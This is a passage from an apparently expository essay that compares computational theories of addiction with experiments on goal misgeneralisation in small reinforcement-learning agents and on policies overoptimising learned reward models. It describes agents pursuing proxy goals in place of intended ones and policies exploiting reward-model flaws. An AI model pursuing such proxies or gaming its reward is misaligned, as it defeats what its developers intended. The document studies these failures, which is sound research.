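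The Málaga students had pursued gold for up to three days, but most of them stopped after one sentence about its price. They had wanted gold because it brought money, and they still wanted money. A preference for a means can change immediately while the preference for the end it serves persists, so the result of a devaluation test depends on which of the two the experimenter devalues. The monkeys, by contrast, still looked at those images first even though no drink had followed them for weeks.

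## Addiction as evidence on compulsive reward-seeking

Someone who keeps taking a drug may lose their health, job or family and may want to stop, whereas the monkeys that kept looking at once-rewarded images lost nothing by doing so. Researchers who explain addiction through reward learning disagree about what goes wrong. The drug might inflate the learned value of taking it, make anything associated with it more attractive, or create a response that no longer depends on value. Redish (2021) points out in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* that even the definition of addiction remains elusive.

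Under the prediction-error rule, a learned value cannot settle above the largest reward the learner has received. Any theory that attributes addiction to an inflated value has to explain how the drug raises the value above this limit.

### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

The neuroscientist David Redish offered an explanation in 2004. Dopamine seems to carry the prediction error, and cocaine raises dopamine directly. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, therefore proposed that the drug produces a positive error however accurately the user predicts its effects. For a single step, his rule is:

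δ = max(r − V + D, D)

Here δ is the prediction error, r is the drug's ordinary reward, V is the learned value of taking it, and D is the extra dopamine signal. V still changes by α times the error. D is zero for a natural reward, so learning stops once V matches r, but for a drug the error never falls below D.

With α = 0.1 and D = 0.5, V rises by at least 0.05 at every use. If the drug's ordinary reward is 1 and V starts at zero, V passes 1 at the eleventh use and then grows by exactly 0.05 each time. It reaches about 5.5 after a hundred uses and about 50 after a thousand. V keeps growing only because the error cannot fall below D. If the drug just added 0.5 to each error, without this lower limit, V would settle at 1.5.

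Redish's simulated agent chooses between options in proportion to their values. Given an alternative worth 2, it would choose the drug about 34% of the time after eleven uses, 73% after a hundred and 96% after a thousand. Redish suggested that this kind of choice might explain why some people take less cocaine when a treatment programme pays them in vouchers to abstain, and he predicted that vouchers would work best early in drug use. Costs also matter less as the drug's value grows. A cost of 0.5 is nearly half of that value after eleven uses but only 9% after a hundred.

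Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain would grow without limit. In one variant, he made dopamine 1% less effective with each use. With the numbers above, V would level off at about 5.4, still more than five times the drug's ordinary reward. Lucas, Mokri and colleagues (2009) instead revised the model so that long drug use raises the baseline against which the brain judges rewards.

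### Tests of the model

In blocking, an animal learns little about a new cue because an established one already predicts the reward. The model predicts that blocking will fail with cocaine. If cocaine always produces a prediction error, a light that appears with an established cue for cocaine should still gain value.

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, found that blocking occurred in rats. Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, trained rats on two levers that each delivered a large dose of cocaine, then reduced the dose from one. The rats came to prefer that lever less, which suggests that a smaller dose than expected can lower a learned value.

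Both results count against the lower limit on the error, but they are consistent with a drug that inflates value by a fixed amount. Suppose the drug's ordinary reward is 1 and the drug adds 0.5 to each error. V then settles at 1.5, which is 50% higher than the ordinary reward justifies. At that point the error is zero, so blocking should occur, and a smaller dose would produce a negative error and reduce V.

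More direct experiments show that an artificial dopamine signal can drive learning. *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction* (Keiflin and Janak, 2015) describes rats that had learned that a sound predicted sugar. Experimenters added a visual cue to the sound and stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons when the sugar arrived. The rats learned about the new cue, which they normally would not have done because the sound already predicted the sugar, an effect called blocking. Stimulation between trials did not have this effect. A drug that raises dopamine over several minutes may therefore produce less learning than a precisely timed burst. Keiflin and Janak noted that nobody had yet tested whether dopamine prediction errors play a causal role in drug addiction.

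Redish also predicted that experienced animals would show two dopamine responses, one to the cue and one to the drug itself. Phillips and colleagues had observed both in rats. *Disordered gambling* describes the human evidence as more equivocal. It also raises the larger problem that people become addicted to gambling, which puts no drug into the brain.

*Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a 2026 review, suggests that unpredictable rewards might have a similar effect, because they keep producing prediction errors. But under the standard rule, these errors cancel out. If a machine pays 1 half the time, V settles around 0.5, where each win produces an error of +0.5 and each loss −0.5. If losses had only half the effect of wins, V would settle around 0.67, which is more than the average payout but less than a win. Redish notes that dopamine neurons respond much less to a missing reward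 than to an unexpected one, so such a bias is plausible.

Dopamine is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* cites evidence that mice lacking dopamine still come to prefer cocaine. Redish himself moved towards a broader account in *A unified framework for addiction* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008), which treats addiction as the result of several vulnerabilities in how the brain makes decisions.

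### Wanting without liking

A cue could become too powerful even if its learned value were accurate. In their 1993 theory of incentive sensitisation, Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that repeated drug use sensitises the brain systems that give cues their motivational pull. The theory separates this pull, or "wanting", from "liking", the pleasure of the reward itself. *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes wanting from the conscious expectation of pleasure. Someone might feel a strong urge at the sight of a syringe without expecting to enjoy the drug.

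The 2009 model of incentive salience, introduced in the first section, expresses this by multiplying the remembered reward by a factor κ, which depends on the body's present state. If a cue predicts a reward of 1 and κ rises from 1 to 3, the cue's pull triples at once. This requires no further drug use and no change in the stored value or the pleasure.

In a 2020 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Berridge accepted that dopamine neurons follow the temporal-difference model closely when value depends only on new learning. He objected to applying the model when the animal's state changes between learning and choice. For example, rats that have learned to dislike a cue for extremely salty water are drawn to that cue when they first become short of salt, before they have tasted the water in that state.

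Drugs can produce a similar change. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* reports an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food and learned separately that a cue predicted food. Some rats then received cocaine, followed by a drug-free period. In the final test, the food cue made these rats press more, while rats given no cocaine hardly responded to it. The rats had learned about the cue before receiving any cocaine, so the drug cannot have inflated the cue's value during that learning.

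Lever pressing measures wanting but not liking. To measure liking, Berridge's laboratory recorded rats' facial reactions to sweet tastes, and found that they stayed normal even after the rats had lost nearly all their dopamine. The separation between wanting and liking is therefore well supported in rats, but it is less clear how much it explains about addiction in people. Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, reports that the strength of people's reactions to drug cues does not reliably track the severity of their dependence.

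### From goal to habit to compulsion

Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins developed the theory that drug use passes through three stages. At first, people take the drug because they want its effects. Repetition then turns drug-seeking into a habit. Finally, the habit becomes a compulsion that continues despite repeated harm to the person. At the same time, brain activity is thought to shift towards the upper part of the striatum while control by the prefrontal cortex weakens.

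An ordinary habit lasts only until the person experiences the new value of the outcome. If a drug begins to make someone ill, each dose should weaken the habit of taking it. Habit can therefore explain why a person reaches for a drug without thinking, but the theory needs its final stage, compulsion, to explain why they continue for years as the harm accumulates.

Animal experiments give some support to the idea that drugs promote habits, meaning behavior that continues even after its reward has lost value. In four studies that Hogarth describes, animals learned to work for a drug and for food in separate sessions. They kept working for the drug after it was devalued, but worked less for devalued food. In three other studies, drug-seeking depended on the drug's value early in training but not later. Eight studies found that earlier drug exposure made animals insensitive to the value of food,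 while three found no such effect.

*Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* offers a mechanism for the later stages of addiction. In this model, several levels of the brain assign value to the same behaviour, from the abstract plan of getting a drug down to the movements involved. Early on, punishment quickly makes the abstract plan unattractive, and the user stops. After long use, the lower levels have acquired a strong preference for the behaviour, and punishment has less effect. This matches animal studies in which resistance to punishment developed only after prolonged drug-taking. Redish's rule does not fit those studies, because the error would be at least D even if a severe punishment followed the first dose. The layered model also allows blocking to occur when the reward is a drug.

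### Hogarth's case against habit

Lee Hogarth, a psychologist at the University of Exeter, argues that most addicted people take drugs because they expect the drug to be worth it, especially when they feel bad. People with more severe dependence will pay more for their drug and choose it more often over food or other rewards. Their choices also depend on the drug's current value. In experiments where choices brought no immediate reward, smokers chose tobacco less often after smoking as much as they wanted, taking nicotine replacement or reading health warnings.

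Negative mood can reverse the effect of satiety on drug choice. In one experiment, smokers learned to earn points for tobacco and food and then smoked until they were satisfied. Those put in a positive mood chose tobacco less often than before, while those who reported feeling worse after a negative mood induction chose it more often. In another experiment, drinkers read a positive or negative statement before each choice. The negative statements made people who said they drank to cope choose alcohol more often.

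In Hogarth's explanation, a drink that relieves distress is worth more to a distressed person, so its value can rise and fall within a day. That value need not be wrong or permanently inflated. Someone may sincerely prefer abstinence in the morning and alcohol in the evening. These preferences don't hold generally because they depend on the person's state, but each choice still follows from what the person expects the drink to do.

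Mood affects drug choice most clearly in people who have psychiatric symptoms or use drugs to cope, but many studies have found no stronger effect in people with more severe dependence. Most surveys linking trauma, coping and addiction questioned people only once, so they cannot establish which came first.

Hogarth also reviewed eleven devaluation tests in drug users, of which three supported the habit theory and eight did not. The best-known of the three, *How cocaine addiction can change the brain*, compared 72 people dependent on cocaine with 53 people who had no history of drug abuse. The cocaine users kept responding more for outcomes that had lost their value, but they also knew less about the task, including which actions had led to which outcomes. In the other two supporting tests, people dependent on alcohol and the more dependent smokers also had gaps in what they knew about the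 task, such as which response went with which signal. Someone who never learned which key earned which reward would not know which key to stop pressing when a reward lost its value. Hogarth suggests that these participants were simply less engaged with the task.

The count of eight to three makes the evidence look more one-sided than it is, because the eleven tests come from seven papers, three of which contain a supporting result. Habits have also been hard to detect with devaluation tests in people generally, as the experiments on snacks and money showed, partly because participants have time to override them. A negative result in drug users therefore shows that they can act on a drug's value, but it is weaker evidence that they have no habit.

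Hogarth also objects to the animal evidence because the conditions that reveal habits in rats may be rare in human life. Habits usually appear when an animal has one lever and the lever delivers nothing during the test. If the animal can choose between two rewards, or receives the devalued drug again, its behaviour usually becomes sensitive to the reward's value. A person looking for a drug has other things to do and normally gets the drug.

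### A hundred sessions of working for alcohol

The habit theory implies that enough practice makes drug-seeking insensitive to the drug's value. Smeets, Minnaard and colleagues tested this in 47 rats that had drunk alcohol in their home cages for eight weeks (*On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, 2022). The rats learned to press a lever for alcohol and took devaluation tests after 50 training sessions and again after at least 100. Before each test, they had 45 minutes of access to either alcohol or a weak sugar solution.

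At both points, the rats pressed much less after drinking alcohol, and the size of the reduction did not differ significantly between the two. Smeets and colleagues repeated the test with weaker alcohol, in case the rats had been too sedated to press, and found the same effect.

The result shows that long practice does not always produce an alcohol habit, though other experiments have found habits after prolonged training with alcohol, cocaine and nicotine. The researchers suggest that stronger cues might explain the difference. Their lever also delivered a reward after an average of three presses, whereas animals form habits more readily when rewards depend on elapsed time.

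The researchers also measured how much each rat drank, how hard it would work for alcohol, and how much it drank when they added bitter quinine. Rats that drank more also tended to drink more of the bitter alcohol, with a correlation of 0.47. The other correlations were weak and not statistically significant. Five rats ranked as the most addicted whichever three of the four measures the researchers combined. They drank more, worked harder and consumed more bitter alcohol than rats that never ranked highly, but they had not become significantly more habitual.

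### Telling high value, habit and insensitivity to cost apart

Two proposals from 2026 try to combine the theories. Zou and colleagues describe addiction as a mixture of cue-triggered wanting, habit and the relief of unpleasant states, and list ways to measure each. *Addiction spectrum disorder* (Goto, Krieger and colleagues) places drug addiction, compulsive gambling and addictive eating on one spectrum, with similar processes contributing to all three. Both proposals allow causes to differ between people, as Hogarth does, but neither estimates how much each cause contributes, which would require tests that separate different causes of the same behaviour.

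Someone who keeps taking a harmful drug may value it very highly, may be acting from habit, or may give too little weight to the harm. The following predictions describe each cause on its own:

| Cause | Drug loses its value, test without drug | Person then experiences the devalued drug | Drug carries a cost, free alternative available |
|---|---|---|---|
| High value | Seeks it less at once | Continues to seek it less | Takes the drug if it is worth more than the alternative plus the cost |
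| Habit | Keeps seeking it | Seeks it less with experience | Keeps seeking it until experience of the cost weakens the habit |
| Insensitivity to cost | Seeks it less if the action is not also a habit | Continues to seek it less | Chooses by value, but largely ignores the cost |

Everitt and Robbins's compulsion combines the last two causes, so a compulsive user should keep seeking the drug in all three tests.

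Researchers cannot tell from when an animal stops seeking a drug whether it values the drug highly or gives little weight to the drawbacks of getting it. Suppose one rat values a drug at 9 and gives the pain of electric shocks its full weight, while another values the drug at 3 and gives the pain a third of its weight. Both will accept shocks to get the drug until the pain reaches 9 on the same scale. If the experimenter removes the shocks and offers the rats a choice between the drug and a sweet drink that both value at 5, the first will choose the drug and the second will choose the drink.

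The quinine test has the same weakness. Smeets and colleagues scored rats by the total amount of bitter alcohol they drank. If quinine halves one rat's intake from 4 grams per kilogram to 2 and another's from 2 to 1, the first gets twice the score although both responded equally to the taste. On average, the strongest dose of quinine cut the rats' intake by more than 90%, so it strongly deterred most of them.

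Hogarth collected fifteen animal studies that measured both how much animals kept seeking a drug despite shock and how much they valued the drug. In eleven, animals that resisted shock more also valued the drug more, which he takes as evidence against compulsion. However, nine of those eleven measured value by how hard an animal would work for the drug, or by something similar. Work, like shock, is a drawback of seeking the drug, so an animal that gives too little weight to drawbacks in general would score highly on both measures.

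Researchers studying humans avoid part of this problem by asking people how much of a drug they would consume if it were almost free. Severity of dependence correlates more consistently with that amount than with the price at which people would stop buying. In another study, 127 student drinkers chose between alcohol and food. Those with more symptoms of dependence chose alcohol more often, but were just as likely as the others to switch when the food reward grew or the alcohol was delayed. In one study, however, students with a family history of alcoholism reduced their hypothetical drinking less than other students did when they imagined having responsibilities the next day.

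Measuring value by effort has another drawback with stimulants, because the drug makes animals more active. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* reports that rats worked much less for cocaine when they had to wait ten minutes after each dose, long enough for its stimulant effect to fade. Their effort fell to about the same level as their effort for sweetened water, which did not change with the delay. A free choice between rewards, with enough time between doses, is therefore a better measure of value. Only two of the studies in Hogarth's collection compared such choices with resistance to shock. In one, the animals that resisted shock were also more likely to choose the drug over a natural reward. In the other, resistance to shock was unrelated to whether animals chose the drug over the company of another animal.

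## Experiments with small agents trained from scratch

Researchers can choose every reward a small artificial agent receives and test it on hundreds of choices, whereas those who study addiction cannot control which rewards a person has had and can rarely test one person on that many choices. In these experiments, researchers train a neural network that starts with random parameters, then freeze its parameters and observe how it behaves in situations that were not in its training. In those described below, the reward also matches the intended goal, so a wrong goal must come from how the agent learned.

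### The coin experiment

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. A program generated 100,000 different levels for training, so an agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. In every level, the coin lay at the far right against a wall.

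In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. Going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned to go right. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. Unlike an agent that hacks its reward, the coin agent scored badly on its training reward once the coin was moved.

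An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it fairly often, because the coin is often on its path. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by making the coin invisible, and their trained agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this estimate would predict. *CoinRun* (2023) reports similar figures from a repeat of the experiment. A standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and even that gap may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

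Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it, and that doing so in more levels helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) but varied the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere. An agent therefore needs levels in which running to the end fails, but it doesn't need to see the coin in every possible place. The 100,000 original levels varied in almost every way except the coin's position, and that variety had not helped.

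### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where the cheese always lay in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at varying spots in a region around the corner, so that going to the corner no longer always worked. These agents still relied on the location until the region was quite large, which shows that a proxy for the goal can survive some training that contradicts it.

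Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. In the test, the maze contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It is hard to call this choice wrong, because a designer who wanted lines would have given the agent the same rewards during training as one who wanted yellow things.

In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Keys had been useful in training only for opening chests,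 but the agent kept pursuing them when they no longer helped it do that.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that are achieved more often, as collecting keys is. They list two conditions for goal misgeneralisation: training must be varied enough for the agent to become competent, and some proxy must correlate with the goal during training but not afterwards. Almost any realistic task meets both. Whether an agent then learns the proxy depends on the learner's biases. The two sides in the dispute over reward-seeking also disagree about these biases.

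### One ranking for many objects

The coin experiment shows that an agent learned the wrong goal, but it tests only one or two preferences at a time. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested agents on enough choices to check whether those choices were consistent with one another.

Their agents moved through mazes of 8 by 8 squares, looking for an object that was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, a diamond, a plus sign or a ring. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1, and each step that didn't reach it gave a reward of -0.1. The researchers trained one agent on each of the twelve objects. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different one of the eight red or black objects, which was sometimes the original object. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with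 two, for a total of 108.

For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes. The 24 possible objects make 276 pairs. For each pair, they put each agent in 100 mazes and recorded which object it reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps.

To test coherence, they gave every object a score for each agent, much as Elo ratings do for chess players. The difference between two scores predicts how often the agent will choose one object over the other. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, averaged over 298 agents. That average includes 190 further agents whose training mazes sometimes contained a second, worthless object, and it excludes pairs in which the agent chose both objects about equally often.

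An agent that preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A would have failed this test. Some of the remaining 10% of errors are probably noise, because a split of 55 to 45 was enough for a pair to count, and an agent with no preference will often produce a split that large in 100 mazes. The agents' preferences were therefore close to coherent, although no part of the training required them to be.

The choices also suggest why the agents are coherent. Brown and Young fitted a simpler description in which each agent has one value for every colour and one for every shape, and an object is worth the sum of the two. On their measure of error, random guessing scores 0.368 and the best possible set of separate object scores gets 0.092. The simpler description gets 0.125, so it achieves most of that improvement over guessing. An agent that adds up features like this will rank any set of objects consistently,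 including ones it has never seen. Its coherence may therefore be due more to how simple the objects are than to reward learning in general.

### What remains after a second goal

Brown and Young directly tested whether preferences persist by training agents on one goal and then another. An agent that first learned to find a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds in the final tests. Features that had appeared only in the first goal were worth much more to the two-stage agents overall than to comparable agents that had never trained on them.

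The agent's preference for blue diamonds did persist, but the test was easy because the second-stage mazes in this comparison contained only the new goal. The agent never had the chance to learn that going to a blue diamond no longer earned a reward, so its preference may have persisted because nothing contradicted it. A harder test would fill the second-stage mazes with blue diamonds that earn nothing.

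When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also limited what the agent learned in the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. This resembles blocking in animals. An agent that seeks out red things will find the red cross anyway, so its rewards do little to teach it about the shape. In some of these cases, the agent's rewards did not drop when its goal changed.

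Order therefore mattered when the goals shared a feature. Agents that met crosses in the second stage often valued them much less than agents that met them in the first. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common. They also found that agents trained on a greater variety of features pursued more of the test objects.

Shape usually attracted the agents more than colour did, and black, also the colour of the maze walls, attracted them least. The agent trained on a red cross pursued mainly crosses, but the one trained on a red diamond pursued mainly red. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour counted for more than shape with their yellow gem. Both teams used convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images, so the general type of network is not enough to predict which feature an agent will pursue.

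### A model of how the values form

Brown and Young built a model called latent policy gradients to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers that determine the value of each colour and shape.

The value of an object, v, is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The chance that the agent reaches a lone object is p = e^v / (1 + e^v), so an object worth 0 has a 50% chance. The model then simulates training by adjusting the hidden numbers, step by step, to increase

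J = p + τ · h(p)

The first term is the chance of reaching the goal. The second, h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), is greatest when p is 50%, so it keeps p from reaching 100%. The two terms balance when v = 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted value for τ was about 0.7, which limits v to about 1.4 and the chance of reaching the goal to 80%. A second stage of training starts from the numbers the first stage ended with.

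Suppose every colour and shape starts at zero and the agent learns about all of them equally fast. Training on a red cross must then raise the sum of "red" and "cross" to 1.4, so each rises to 0.7. If the agent has already trained on a red diamond, "red" starts at 0.7 when training on the red cross begins. The sum then has to rise by only 0.7, so "red" and "cross" each gain 0.35. The table gives the results for several training histories.

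| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

These sums reproduce the main findings. In the second row, blue and diamond keep their full value after the second stage because the updates never apply to them. The last two rows show that a shared feature gains value and halves what the agent learns about the new feature. In that case, reversing the order changes the outcome. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, which Brown and Young cite as an inspiration, follows the same logic.

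The full model also lets the agent learn some features faster than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. With the fitted numbers, about two thirds of a red cross's value comes from its shape and 56% of a red diamond's value comes from its colour, which matches what those two agents preferred.

The model uses the same 57 parameters for all 298 agents. Its error was 0.151, compared with 0.204 for a version that used only the last stage of training. In clear cases, it identified an agent's preferred object 88% of the time when scored on all three outcomes (either object or neither) and 79% of the time when scored on the two objects alone. After Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages much better than chance.

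A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, with an error of 0.153. Order can make a large difference to a particular agent, but it explains little of the variation across all agents, far less than what they trained on. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so they could not measure how much two agents with the same history would differ by chance.

### Why good average scores permit a wrong goal

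A designer can't add the right 2% of levels without knowing which proxy an agent might learn. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) first work out when ordinary training allows an agent to learn the wrong goal.

They divide levels into two kinds. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. For example, if the proxy is to go to the corner, a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy scores more than some amount C below the best possible score on the true goal. Moving the cheese away from the corner usually makes the level distinguishing.

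Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average score is at most α below the best. Real training finds a good but imperfect policy. If it stops at any policy whose average is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at one that pursues the proxy.

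For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner has an average score at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that gets within 0.02 of the best average cannot rule this mouse out. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of deployment mazes, and the mouse scores more than 0.5 below the best in each of them, its average there will be more than 0.45 below the best.

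The theorem shows that a bad policy can pass, but not that training will find it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has a similar result for training environments that fit two goals equally well, and it also covers only what may happen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore trained agents in three simple grid worlds, varying the fraction of levels that distinguished the intended goal from a proxy. When the proxy was a corner of the maze, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, and the figure was also about 10% in a game with keys and chests. When the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough, and much longer training lowered the requirement only slightly.

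The theorem applies equally to a corner and a dish, so the tenfold difference must come from how the agents learned. The difference also shows that the 2% that worked in CoinRun may not be enough for other games or proxies. In the corner maze, the same percentage would have produced a mouse that ignores cheese.

### Training where the agent falls furthest short

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a different objective, called minimax expected regret. Regret is the gap between an agent's score in a level and the best possible score there. An adversary searches for the levels with the most regret, and training adjusts the policy to minimize that worst-case regret. If a mouse ignores the cheese, mazes with the cheese far from the corner produce high regret, so the adversary selects more of them.

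The second theorem is that any policy within ε of the best result on this objective also scores within ε of the best in deployment, however rare distinguishing levels were originally. This holds because a policy can see which level it is in, so some policy does as well as possible in every level and has zero regret. A policy within ε of that result has a regret of at most ε even in its worst level, so its average regret over any mixture of levels is also at most ε. With ε at 0.02, the mouse that loses 0.5 whenever the cheese moves would no longer be within ε of the best result.

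Choosing the levels with the lowest scores would work less well than choosing those with the highest regret. Some mazes have no route to the cheese, so every policy scores zero there, and an adversary that minimizes the score could choose only those mazes. Their regret is also zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret would not favor them.

The guarantee assumes that the adversary finds the worst levels and that deployment contains only levels it could have chosen. If the cheese lay on a dish in every maze the adversary could build, an agent that pursued dishes instead of cheese would have no regret. The reward must also be correct in unusual levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it may be wrong there, in which case the method could train an agent heavily on the designer's mistake.

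The researchers tested two existing methods that approximate the objective. Both store levels with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. One can only reuse levels it has already encountered, while the other, ACCEL, also creates new levels by making small changes to stored ones. In the corner maze, both methods led to the right goal when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it the exact regret for each level. It then worked in all three worlds at every fraction above zero that they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

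The methods failed when distinguishing levels were extremely rare or absent, because the adversary had few or none to store and the changes ACCEL made to levels in the main experiments could not create them. In a separate experiment where ACCEL could move the cheese out of the corner, it prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal even when training started with no distinguishing levels.

The other failure came from estimating regret. Outside simple grids, nobody can calculate the best possible score in every level, so the practical version uses the highest score the agent has achieved in that level. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is zero, although its real regret is two chests. The adversary then ignores a level in which the agent has a lot to learn. In the world of keys and chests, where the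 agent rarely scored highly in distinguishing levels by chance, ACCEL with these estimates did worse than ordinary training.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

These experiments treat a goal as whatever best explains an agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues make this precise by testing whether a path through a grid is better explained by the agent heading for some square or by it following fixed rules about what to do beside a wall or an open space. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if the first explanation fits better and the reward is low. Their test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the wrong square were goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths from a policy that had got lost.

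The calculation is impractical in environments much larger than a grid, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify how low the reward must be. A more basic problem is that several goals can explain the same behaviour. The coin agent might have been trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues separated these two by making the wall passable. Their agent was trained with a policy, which chooses actions, and a critic, which stores learned values and helps train the policy. The critic rated positions next to the end wall highest, and its ratings did not change noticeably when a coin was visible. But all 114 times the agent reached the wall, the policy moved it through and kept it going right, away from the positions the critic rated highest. The critic and the policy had learned different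 proxies, neither of which was the coin. Even a full record of a system's learned values may therefore not be enough to predict what it will do.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to larger systems. Each of these agents learned a single kind of game from random parameters, and most of them had only one thing to find. The features they preferred partly reflect how their networks process images, and Brown and Young expect other designs to have different biases. A language model starts reinforcement learning with extensive knowledge, and its developers can tell it which goal they mean, whereas none of the coin agents could have understood an instruction to collect the coin.

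## Experiments on learned reward models

The coin agents learned a wrong goal from a correct reward. With language models, it is often unclear whether the reward is correct, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer and developers rely on a reward model instead. Researchers have measured how far a policy can raise a reward model's score before the policy's answers get worse.

### Fitting a reward model to judgements

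Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for each answer. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the model scores the preferred answer 0.5 below the rejected one, it assigns the actual choice a probability of only 38%, and the update raises the preferred answer's relative score in proportion to the 62% assigned to the rejected answer. Adding 10 to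 every score changes nothing because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

The model can use any feature that helps predict the choices. Suppose people pick the longer answer 60% of the time, because longer answers tend to contain more information. A model that relied on length alone would learn to score the longer answer about 0.41 higher. It would give the same bonus to an answer that was longer only because it contained repetition.

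### Training a policy on the scores

Developers then train the policy on these scores, usually with the KL penalty described earlier, so that training maximises

average score − λ × KL divergence

where λ is the penalty weight. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/λ) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose 1% of a model's replies begin with "Okay", and the reward model scores these replies 0.5 higher than similar ones that begin differently. With λ at 0.1, the best policy begins 60% of its replies with "Okay". With λ at 0.5, it begins only 2.7% of them that way, but the stronger penalty would equally limit the spread of a real improvement worth 0.5.

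Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy further. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the original policy is then ln n − (n − 1)/n, regardless of which answers the reward model scores highly.

### Gold models and the first scaling laws

Measuring drift directly would require paying people to judge answers at every stage of optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true ones. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold scores of the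 policy's answers during optimisation.

The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing, which is overoptimisation. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers found that two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes the early improvement and β the force that later reverses it. Both depend on the reward model, and each method has its own pair. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n selection gives the following gains:

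| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
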